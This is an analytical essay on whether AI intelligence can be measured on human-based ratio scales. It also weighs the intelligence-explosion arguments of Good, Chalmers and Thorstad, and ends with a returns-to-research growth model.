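A scale built on people can show that an AI has passed the best human, but not by how much. Researchers have still tried to build a ratio scale from human performance by rating how much each task demands, then estimating what share of the world's population could do it.

### Eighteen kinds of demand

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate test questions on 18 scales in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Eleven cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two, unusualness and length, account for features that can make a question harder without requiring more ability. For example, ten easy sums marked as a single question are harder to get right than one sum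 but need no more skill at arithmetic.

Levels run from 0, for no demand, to "5+". In one puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the solver must say where Sally will look for it. For this puzzle, Zhou and colleagues suggest level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for working with numbers. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and on a sample its ratings agreed well with those of five of the researchers.

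A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right, excluding questions that demand more of another ability. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. Unlike a score on Epoch's index, this figure stays the same when new AI models are added to the comparison. It also depends less on the mix of questions. Repeating the hardest science questions 500 times would cut Llama's average score from 62% to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

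Zhou and colleagues designed the levels as ratio scales, so that level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. They say this means that doubling the level halves the log-odds of success, but their curves contradict this. Llama has a 50% chance of success at level 4.3, so its log-odds there are zero. At half that level, its chance is above 50% and its log-odds are positive, so doubling the level reduces them to zero instead of halving them. If each doubling halved the log-odds, they would stay positive, and Llama's chance of success would never fall to 50%, however hard the question.

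The ratings are still useful for predicting which questions a model will get right. A separate program used them to compare pairs of questions from benchmarks it had never seen, where the model had passed one and failed the other. It rated the passed question as the likelier success about 75% of the time, compared with 69% for a language model fine-tuned for the same job. But the program uses only the order of the levels, because it checks only whether each one lies above or below certain cut-offs. Its accuracy therefore doesn't support the claim that the levels form a ratio scale.

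### From levels to shares of humanity

Zhou and colleagues set the levels by a rule of thumb that about one person in 10 can answer a level 2 question, one in 100 a level 3 question, and so on. The Sally puzzle fits this rule badly. At level 4, only about one person in 1,000 should be able to solve it, but most children can by about the age of five.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, set out to replace the rule of thumb with data. If *p* is the share of the world's population that would succeed at a task, the task's level is

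*L* = −log_*B*(*p*).

The base *B* is the factor by which success becomes rarer with each level. With *B* = 10 and eight billion people, the levels look like this:

| Level | Share who would succeed | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everyone | 8 billion |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 800 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 80 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| 8 | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| 9.9 | 1 in 8 billion | 1 |

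On this scale, doubling the level squares the rarity, so one in 100 becomes one in 10,000, and doubling again gives one in 100 million. Changing the logarithm's base multiplies every level by the same number, as changing from metres to feet does with lengths.

Combining two tasks can add their levels, as laying two rods end to end adds their lengths. Suppose one person in 100 can read Arabic and one in 100 can repair a car engine, so each task has level 2. If the two skills are unrelated, one person in 10,000 can do both, and the combined task has level 2 + 2 = 4. But human abilities tend to go together, which is why psychologists speak of *g*, so the levels of most combined tasks would be lower than the sum.

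*L* is therefore a ratio scale of rarity, which is not the same as ability. Using the rarity itself would be just as valid, and would make a level 4 task 100 times as demanding as a level 2 task instead of twice as demanding. Like IQ, rarity also depends only on rank. About 0.04% of people have an IQ above 150, so a task that only they can do is at level 3.4, while a task that only the top half of people can do is at level 0.3. By this measure, someone with an IQ of 150 has about 11 times the ability of the average person, whereas dividing their IQs, which are based on the same ranking, gives a ratio of 1.5.

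The scale's zero point is not settled either. A question that one person in 10 can answer is at level 2 by the rule of thumb and level 1 by the formula. A question that one in 1,000 can answer is at level 4 by the rule of thumb and level 3 by the formula. The harder question's level is therefore twice the easier one's by the rule of thumb, but three times by the formula.

### Estimating how the whole world would do

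Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues started from published results on five sets of questions, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, a public set of reasoning questions called ICAR, and a two-minute test of middle-aged and older people in Britain. They then used language models to adjust the results to represent everyone alive. For example, 19% of 15-year-olds in PISA correctly worked out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. The models had to estimate the percentage of all people who could do the same, allowing for age, schooling, illness and how much people forget.

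To check the method, Romero and colleagues gave the models the success rate of one subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, and asked them to estimate the rate of the full sample. This adjustment helped on ICAR, where the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 when the subgroup's rate was left unchanged. It did little or no good on TIMSS, where the models were wrong by 12 to 16 points, compared with about 13 for the unchanged rate. The models' estimates correlated at about 0.59 with the real results in a group of countries that included the United States and England, but at only 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, South Korea and Egypt.

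An error of 3 percentage points matters little for a question that half the world can answer, but it could ruin the estimate for a hard one. If one person in 10,000 can answer a question, its level is 4, but an estimate that is 3 percentage points too high would put it at 1.5. Errors on very hard questions may well be smaller than this, but the check doesn't show whether they are. It also tested only estimates of a whole sample from part of it, which is much easier than estimating the world from a sample.

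Romero and colleagues also compared the ratings with the estimated success rates to find the base for each kind of demand. The bases ranged from 32 for length and 17 for attention, through 5 for knowledge, to 1.3 for spatial reasoning, so one level does not mean the same thing on every scale. Going up two levels makes success about 1,000 times as rare on the length scale, but less than twice as rare on the spatial one. An AI at level 4 on both would therefore be far more exceptional by human standards on the length scale than on the spatial one.

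### Past level 10

With a base of 10, the highest finite level is 9.9, for a task that only one person in the world can do. If nobody can do a task, *p* is 0 and the level is infinite, however close the best human comes. No person can multiply two ten-digit numbers in a tenth of a second, so a simple computer program that does it is off the scale.

Romero and colleagues compare their approach to horsepower, a unit James Watt based on horses that now describes engines. But Watt needed horses only to set the size of the unit. Power is work divided by time, so engineers can measure a 3,000-horsepower locomotive without comparing it to horses. A scale of rarity needs people at every level, because it defines each level by how few people reach it.

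One way to extend the scale is to imagine more people. Including everyone who has ever lived, roughly 100 billion people, would extend it only to level 11. Level 12 would be what one person in a trillion could do, and to describe that we would have to assume how ability is distributed in a range where there are no people to test the assumption on. An IQ of 300 has the same problem.

Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of written descriptions, for levels 5 to 10 and above, which raters would apply to questions now labelled 5+. This might put hard questions in a sensible order, but it is less clear how a rater who can't solve either of two questions would know that one demands twice as much as the other. A few strong models already have published ability scores above 5, beyond any level the raters used, because the researchers extended the fitted curves. They did so partly by assuming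 that every model fails completely at level 20, and a different assumption would give those models different scores.

Other methods don't need people at the top of the scale. Chess engines play each other, so their ratings can keep rising after they surpass the best human. Researchers can also estimate a puzzle's difficulty in bits when nobody has solved it. Both methods can rank systems that exceed all human ability, but neither continues the human scale, so the distance from the best human remains undefined.

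### One dimension or many?

The scales so far measure one ability at a time. To call an AI smarter than people overall, someone has to combine them.

There is some evidence that a single number describes AI models fairly well. In 2023 David Ilić found one general factor in their benchmark scores, comparable to *g* in humans. But Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the same year (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), and Epoch AI's Greg Burnham found two in 2025. The ADeLe Team, which developed the 18 scales, attributes the disagreement mainly to changes in the models and to narrow sets of tests. This kind of analysis detects an ability only if models differ in it, so it would miss both spelling and journey planning if every model in a study could spell and none could plan a journey.

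Even if AI models share a general factor, that would not place them on the same scale as people. Among children aged 4 to 14, height and vocabulary rise together, so one factor would describe both quite well but be useless for comparing adults. AI models may be similar, because newer and larger ones tend to be better at most things.

Different tasks are hard for people and for AI models. Most people get nearly everything right on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions. Many AI models have shown the opposite pattern, and no single ranking can reproduce both results. A version of Epoch's index from August 2026 therefore rates every test-taker on four abilities instead of one, and includes human results.

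| Ability | Best AI models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group, including committees of experts |
| Long practical tasks on a computer | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question-and-answer tests | Below people, but nobody had run the newest models on these tests |

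Four abilities predicted missing scores much better than one did. But only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the calculation needed extra assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best AI models were worse than the average person at abstract puzzles.

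The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI's abilities to remain uneven. They call an intelligence "strange" if its pattern of strengths and weaknesses is unlike ours. An image classifier may recognise objects reliably in a huge range of conditions and still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such mistakes to optical illusions, which fool people without proving that people lack general intelligence. They argue by the same reasoning that a high score on an IQ test doesn't prove that an AI has general intelligence.

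They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but they argue against measuring it on a single scale. The possible goals and environments are extremely numerous, and there is no neutral way to sort them into types and weight each type. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally plausible one gives it a very different score. Legg and Hutter's formula has this problem too, since its weights depend on the choice of reference machine.

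The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) went further, concluding that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence is not a single dimension. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the version of the essay on his site The Technium, he writes that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and that a squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns.

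Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept Kelly's premise that intelligence isn't a simple scalar, but not the conclusion. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that animal intelligence isn't a scalar either, yet humans are still far ahead of chimpanzees. They argue that AI could open up a similar gap over humans.

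Yudkowsky and Soares seem right about the logic, because Kelly's examples show that some pairs of minds cannot be ranked, but other pairs might still be. Humans can be far ahead of chimpanzees without beating them at every task. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee named Ayumu recalled the positions of briefly flashed numerals better than university students did, although people who practised later caught up. Few would conclude from this that humans and chimpanzees are too different to compare. But the example shows only that one mind can be far ahead of another, and gives no reason to think that AI will get that far ahead of humans.

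### Better at every task

One kind of comparison needs neither weights nor units. Suppose the best human and two AI systems have these scores:

| Task | Best human | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Forecasting | 50 | 40 | 55 |
| Negotiation | 70 | 75 | 71 |

System A beats the best human on a simple average, by 68 to 60, but loses by 44 to 52 if forecasting counts for nine-tenths of the total and the other tasks share the rest equally. System B beats the best human at every task, so it wins whatever the weights. It also still wins if the scores on any task are stretched without changing their order. Saying that an AI is better than every human at every task therefore requires only an ordinal scale for each task, and the claim still makes sense when the AI is past level 10.

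"Every task" cannot mean literally every task. A child could easily name a word that System B will not name, but System B never can. Someone has to list the tasks that count, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does this loosely with the phrase "virtually all domains of interest". The comparison also doesn't show how much better System B is. It leads by one point in negotiation, and the result would be the same if it led by a thousand.

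People disagree about whether any AI will surpass humans at every task. Kelly expects that no single AI will, because every design involves trade-offs, and notes that no one machine beats an average person at every physical feat. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably keep some advantages for as long as AI is built differently from us. These predictions are less convincing than the case against a single scale. A different design is a reason to expect different strengths, but it doesn't imply that any particular human strength will stay out of reach. Chess engines work very differently from human players and still beat them at virtually every part of the game. A single AI system could also call on specialised programs, as a person uses a calculator. But a single exception would make it false that AI surpasses people at every task, so that claim could remain false long after AI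 had passed people at nearly everything that matters to them.

Several popular claims can be restated in these terms:

| Claim | Version that needs no scale of intelligence |
|---|---|
| AI will be smarter than any human | It will beat the best human at every task on a stated list |
| AI will be smarter than all of humanity combined | It will beat any team of people at every task on the list |
| Each AI will be smarter than the last | Each will beat its predecessor at every task on the list |
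| AI will be ten times as smart as a human | It will do every task on the list as well as a person in a tenth of the time |
| AI will think 10,000 times as well as a human | None |
| AI's intelligence will double every year | None |

The version about speed still gives a true multiple of human ability, and it doesn't require weighting the tasks because it uses the smallest speed advantage on any of them. If a machine is ten times as fast as a person at one task and 500 times as fast at all the others, it is at least ten times as fast at everything on the list. A claim that intelligence doubles every year makes sense only if we replace intelligence with something measurable, such as speed or cost.

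## Does a more intelligent designer build a still more intelligent one?

A more intelligent designer might build a still more intelligent one, but a series of machines that each improve on their designer could still level off a little above human ability. I. J. Good made the original case for expecting more in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

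Good was partly answering people who argued that building a machine with human intelligence was pointless because it is easier to make human brains by having children. He agreed that a machine of only ordinary ability would be a waste of money but, without any data, thought it fairly probable that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one.

Good's argument requires only that machines can be ranked by intelligence. It sets no minimum size for the improvements, so it can't show that later machines will be far more intelligent than the first.

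### From AI to AI++

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's passage into a step-by-step argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses three terms:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AI | A machine at least as intelligent as the average human |
| AI+ | A machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human |
| AI++ | A machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse |

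The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

Each premise assumes that nothing stops people or machines from using their abilities to build better machines. A war or an energy shortage could stop them. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is that people or machines will not want to continue, or will prevent others from continuing.

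Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce it much faster with foresight. He also expects that people will eventually be able to simulate a brain. AI now outperforms people at some tasks and trails them at others, so whether this premise has already come true depends on which tasks are counted.

Chalmers calls the second premise the extension premise. It relies on people finding a method of making AI that they can easily improve. Not every method of making intelligence is like this. Chalmers points out that having better sex doesn't produce more intelligent babies. A more accurate simulation of a brain is also no more intelligent once the copy is good enough. But programmers can improve almost any program, and probably learning algorithms too. The premise seems fairly safe, because it requires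 only one step past the best human. Rejecting it would mean believing that human intelligence happens to lie at or near a limit.

The third premise, amplification, is the most important to the argument. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose the most intelligent human scores 100 on some scale, and people can build a machine that scores 110. That machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers, so by the thesis its best design is 10% better than theirs and scores 121.

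### Growing for ever, or never reaching 200

If each machine continues to score 10% higher than the one before, the scores run 110, 121, 133.1 and so on. The eighth machine passes 200, the 25th passes 1,000 and the 49th passes 10,000. The scores have no upper limit as long as the 10% gains continue.

Whether any of these machines is AI++ depends on what "as far beyond" means. Suppose a mouse scores 1 and a human scores 100. If the gap between them is a difference, it is 99 points, so AI++ begins at 199 and the eighth machine qualifies. If the gap is a ratio, AI++ begins at 10,000, and only the 49th machine qualifies. Measuring the gap as a difference requires an interval scale, and measuring it as a ratio requires a ratio scale. A ranking alone can show that a machine is better than every human, but it can't show that the machine is AI++ because it doesn't measure the size of the gap.

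Suppose instead that the scores run 100, 150, 175, 187.5, with each gain half as large as the one before. The first machine in this line scores 150, which the other line doesn't pass until its fifth machine. Every machine is still better than its designer, so Good's claim remains true, but no machine ever reaches 200.

Chalmers thinks shrinking gains may be the most serious obstacle within intelligence itself. In his example, a 10% gain leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. If the gains keep halving, no machine in the series will be more than about 21% more intelligent than the first.

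The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains reaches a limit. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity* (2012), a response to 26 commentaries, that his argument already requires each machine to beat its designer by at least as much as the first AI+ beat its own. That answers McDermott's logical objection, but it leaves open whether machines could keep making gains of that size.

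Chalmers also reports a parody that a teacher suggested at a discussion in Berkeley. A superteacher is someone we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. People have trained teachers for thousands of years without such an explosion. Chalmers replies that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better, and that the capacity of the brain may limit what anyone can learn. Machine designers, unlike teachers, can change the capacity of what they build. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone cannot guarantee an explosion, and something like the proportionality thesis must also be true.

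### The same machines on three scales

Whether the thesis is true can depend on how we score the machines. Suppose that each machine scores twice as much as its designer on scale A. Scale B adds 100 points for every doubling on scale A. Scale C divides 10,000 by the score on scale A and subtracts the result from 200.

| Machine | Scale A | Scale B | Scale C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 100 | 100 |
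| Second | 200 | 200 | 150 |
| Third | 400 | 300 | 175 |
| Fourth | 800 | 400 | 187.5 |

The gain is 100% each time on scale A. It shrinks from 100% to 50% and then 33% on scale B, and from 50% to 17% and then 7% on scale C, which reproduces the line that never reaches 200. All three scales measure the same machines and rank them in the same order.

Chalmers recognises this problem, writing that almost any measure on which the argument works can be rescaled, perhaps logarithmically, so that the argument fails. He proposes using only measures that agree well enough with our intuitions about intelligence. That would exclude some bizarre scales, but intuition is a weak guide to how large an improvement is, as shown by the mismatch between Epoch's index and people's impressions of GPT-5.

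We can avoid choosing a scale by asking whether the line reaches a particular machine, such as one that beats any team of people at every task on a stated list. Suppose the tenth machine can do this. It scores 51,200 on scale A, 1,000 on scale B and about 199.8 on scale C, but the line reaches it whichever scale we use. Levelling off matters only if it happens before that machine.

### An explosion without a measure of intelligence

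Chalmers's other response is to replace intelligence in the argument with two narrower capacities, *G* and *H*. Machines with more *G* must be able to build machines with still more of it. His example is programming ability. *H* is a capacity that people care about and that rises with *G*, such as a particular kind of reasoning.

Write *G*(*x*) for a machine's score on the first capacity and *G*′(*x*) for the highest score among the machines it could build. Chalmers requires that whenever machine *a* scores higher than machine *b*,

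*G*′(*a*) / *G*′(*b*) ≥ *G*(*a*) / *G*(*b*).

If people score 100 and can build a machine that scores 110, that machine has 1.1 times their ability, so it can build one that scores at least 1.1 × 110 = 121. The condition on *H* is much looser, requiring only that any given level of *H* be reachable with enough *G*.

This removes the need for a general measure of intelligence, but the argument still depends on a scale. On scale B, the second machine scores twice as much as the first, but the machine it builds scores only 1.5 times as much as the one the first built (300 against 200). The condition therefore fails on scale B, although it holds on scale A. The argument is stronger if *G* has a true zero, as would be the case if *G* were the speed at which a machine completes a fixed list of programming tasks. Researchers could then test the proportionality thesis.

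Chalmers finds it more plausible that the capacity to do science would rise along with *G* than that the capacity to be happy would. He adds that a machine needn't have an ability itself if it can build other machines that do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett complained that any measure people devise will be centred on humans. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about. His reply seems right, but it doesn't help with choosing the scale.

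Speed gives the clearest case. Suppose computing speed doubles for every two years of work by chip designers, and machines then take over the design work. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. An endless series of doublings would fit into four years, although the laws of physics would end it sooner. Chalmers credits this argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. Speed has true multiples, so the argument doesn't depend on how the scale is labelled. But it assumes that thinking is the only part of the work that takes time and that each doubling is no harder than the last.

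In 2012 Chalmers suggested that speed and numbers might be enough to far exceed human intelligence even if better designs ran out. He imagined a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so this being would work at least that many times as fast as the whole project. Chalmers puts it at least as far above us as we are above dogs. The speed multiple is well defined, but the comparison with dogs is only a judgement, and Vinge's example of a dog's mind running very fast suggests it could be wrong.

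### How strong is the claim about growth?

Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries concentrated on the proportionality thesis, because he thought the prospects for an explosion might depend largely on it. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, later examined it closely in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024). Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but objects to the claim about the growth that is supposed to follow. A working paper with the same title (Thorstad, 2022) had called the assumptions about growth "implausible". The published version calls them "undersupported", which is easier to defend.

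Thorstad argues that sustained, accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population. It wrongly implied that the population, now about eight billion, would become infinite by 2026.

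This objection is strong against Bostrom's model but weaker against Chalmers, who allows decades for each step. If AI++ means 100 times human intelligence, as Chalmers suggests it might, 49 successive gains of 10% are enough to reach it. Doing this in 20 years would take a new machine about every five months, and the pace would not have to increase. The gains would still have to stay at 10%, however, and Thorstad is right that nobody has shown they would.

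Chalmers supports steady gains mainly with the example of Alan Turing, whose design ability he says was only slightly greater than an average person's, yet who designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, is weak evidence about the fortieth generation of self-improving machines. Turing also had contemporaries who may well have been more intelligent but designed no computers, so intelligence and design ability are not the same thing. It is also not obvious that the difference between Turing and an average person was small, because Chalmers is comparing it with the difference between a computer and nothing, and the two have no common unit. The example therefore gives the proportionality thesis hardly any support.

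### Harder ideas, bottlenecks and limits

Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves, regardless of who works on them.

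These figures are good evidence that research gets harder, but growth can continue anyway. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years throughout the period because companies increased their research effort as fast as its productivity fell. The prospect of rapid growth in AI depends on whether AI could increase research effort faster than the problems get harder.

Bottlenecks could also slow an explosion. If a process has ten equally long steps and nine of them become instantaneous, the whole process is only ten times as fast. Thorstad expects some steps to be hard to speed up, such as mining materials and building factories. He also says a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion, but the example doesn't show this, since a process limited to ten times its original speed can still do a decade's work in a year.

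Physical limits can stop growth completely. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, and that packing in more of them makes the chips overheat. Growth in machine intelligence presumably ends somewhere too. But we can't infer from the limits on transistors whether the limit on intelligence lies just above the human level or far beyond it. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the upper limit.

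### Does vast computing power bring only modest gains?

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion to the number of transistors, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent in 50 years. Thorstad finds this hard to believe and asks what notion of intelligence could make it true.

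Most of the evidence comes from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which estimates how much performance in five fields improved with each tenfold increase in computing power.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Is the scale logarithmic? |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | Yes |
| Go | 246 Elo points | Yes |
| Weather forecasts three days ahead | Error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | No |
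| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | No |
| BP's offshore drilling | Success rate higher by 43 percentage points | No |

Elo ratings in chess and Go are logarithms of winning odds, so a steady climb in Elo is exponential growth in odds. Thorstad's conclusion that exponential growth in computing power has led at best to linear growth in performance is therefore misleading for these games. A gain of 242 Elo points multiplies a program's odds of winning by about four. Chess programs used around 100 million times as much computing power in 2019 as in 1957. At 242 points for each tenfold increase, that adds 1,936 points, which multiplies the odds of winning by about 69,000.

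Thorstad could make the weaker claim that strength grows more slowly than computing power. This is true for single games of chess, where ten times the computing power multiplies the odds of winning by only four. If computing power doubled every two years, strength would double about every 3.3 years. But in best-of-five matches, ignoring draws, ten times the computing power turns even odds into about 16 to 1, so by that measure performance has grown faster than computing power. Because the answer depends on the measure, chess and Go can't show whether intelligence grows quickly or slowly.

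The other three cases don't have this problem. Weather is Thorstad's best example. Forecasting error has a true zero (a perfect forecast), and people care about it directly. The average error three days ahead fell by almost half, from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, while the American weather agency's computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. But tiny differences in today's weather can grow into large ones within days, so the slow progress may reflect how hard the atmosphere is to predict more than any lack of intelligence in the forecasting.

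Protein folding and drilling also support Thorstad, but less strongly. Both scales stop at 100, so neither could show exponential growth for long, even if the intelligence behind it were growing exponentially. Converting the drilling figures into odds would remove that limit, but an oil company cares about the number of successful wells. Raising the success rate from 30% to 73% gives it 2.4 times as many, but takes ten times the computing power. The evidence is also thin. The protein result rests on five data points, and the drilling result on one of the four companies that Thompson and colleagues had meant to study.

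Thorstad invites opponents to supply a measure that has risen exponentially, and says nobody has supplied a plausible one. METR's time horizons, published the following year, are such a measure. But progress across many of the same models is roughly linear on Epoch's index, so this evidence depends on the choice of scale just as much as the chess ratings do.

The objection also concerns hardware, while the proportionality thesis is about design. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that a modern chess program, running on a single computer from 1994, would have played at Garry Kasparov's level. IBM's Deep Blue reached that level a few years later with far more computing power, so better design made up for the whole difference in computing power. Thompson and colleagues also find that computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess programs' ratings. But programming methods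 improved over the same decades that computers got faster, so some of that 88% may be due to design.

### Counting research instead of intelligence

Perhaps the best answer to Thorstad is a reader's comment under *Summary*, an online digest of the paper. The commenter agrees that "intelligence" is too vague to support a rigorous argument, but thinks the strongest case for an explosion doesn't need the concept. AI research could make AI researchers cheaper. If the cost of a year's worth of a human researcher's work falls fast enough, the amount of research grows faster than the problems get harder. Machines would then improve at an accelerating rate even though each improvement takes more work than the last.

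Thorstad's own figure for chips shows how this could happen. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while the research needed for each doubling rose 18-fold, so each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. Suppose AI did all the research, and every doubling also doubled the amount of research AI could do. The next doubling would take 14% more work, but twice as much work would get done each month, so it would take only 57% as long as the last one. Progress would then speed up despite the 18-fold fall in research productivity.

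This version of the argument depends only on quantities with a true zero, such as transistors, costs and years of work. It no longer includes the claim that machines will be 100 or 1,000 times as intelligent as people. The commenter accepts this, and says it matters more in practice that AI would do orders of magnitude more intellectual work than humans.

The commenter also doubts that accelerating growth is such an extraordinary claim, because some estimates show the world economy's growth accelerating over thousands of years. That is a fair point about the burden of proof. But world population followed a similar curve until the 1960s and then stopped following it, so a long history of acceleration is only moderate evidence that it will continue.

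Bottlenecks are a more serious problem for this answer. The calculation for chips assumes that producing the next chip requires only more research, but it also requires a new factory, which costs billions of dollars and takes years to build. Better software doesn't need a new factory, so an intelligence explosion could begin with software.

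## How fast could AI improve once it does its own research?

AI that did all its own research could probably make several years' progress in one year, but progress might not keep accelerating. In the standard model, whether it does depends on a single number, the returns to research (*r*). Progress speeds up if *r* is above one and slows down if it is below. Most central estimates of *r* are a little above one, with ranges that extend well below it. These estimates are for a software intelligence explosion, in which algorithms, data and code improve while the stock of computers stays fixed.

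Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a toy example to show when AI progress would accelerate. One AI researcher fills a set of computers and writes one paper a month. Its first two papers show how to run it on half the computing power, so the same computers can hold two copies. Suppose the next halving takes three papers and the one after that takes 4.5. Two copies finish the three papers in 1.5 months, and four copies finish the 4.5 papers in a little over one month. Each step takes 75% as long as the last, so even infinitely many steps would take only eight months in total. If each halving instead takes three times as many papers as the one before, the steps last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the number of papers needed per halving grows more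 slowly than the number of copies.

### The standard model

The algebraic version comes from a model of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be the level of software, measured by how much research AI can do on the fixed stock of computers, and let *E* be the total research effort. Then

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *E*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*),

where *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* describes how much extra effort helps. If *λ* is 1, twice the effort doubles the growth rate, but *λ* is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* describes how much harder the next improvement becomes as software gets better.

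The best-known evidence that *β* is above zero is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that several fields needed more and more research to maintain the same rate of progress. The figure of an 18-fold fall in the productivity of chip research is theirs. AI research has used up easy gains too. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an improvement that researchers can discover only once.

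Now suppose AI supplies all the research effort. *E* then rises in proportion to *A*, and the equation becomes

growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(*λ* − *β*).

If the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* is above one, better software makes software improve faster. This condition serves the same purpose as Chalmers's proportionality thesis, but researchers can try to measure *r*.

Ideas can get much harder to find while *r* stays well above one. Chip designers kept growth steady by raising their research effort 18-fold (about 4.2 doublings) while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times. Growth stays steady only if *E*^*λ* rises as fast as *A*^*β*, so 4.2*λ* = 21*β*, and *r* = *λ*/*β* is about 5.

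### From one doubling a year to infinity

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^0.39. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long as the last.

Suppose *A* initially grows at a rate of one doubling a year. Growth then speeds up, so the first doubling takes 10.5 months. The table compares this case with one where the exponents are equal and one where their values are swapped.

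| Doubling | *r* = 1.39 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10.5 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| Second | 8.0 months | 12 months | 18.1 months |
| Third | 6.1 months | 12 months | 23.7 months |
| Fourth | 4.7 months | 12 months | 31.0 months |
| First ten together | 41 months | 10 years | 52 years |
| Endless doublings | 44 months | Never | Never |

If *r* is 0.72, software keeps improving indefinitely, but a thousandfold gain (ten doublings) takes half a century. If *r* is 1.39, the same gain takes less than three and a half years, and *A* becomes infinite after about 3.7 years.

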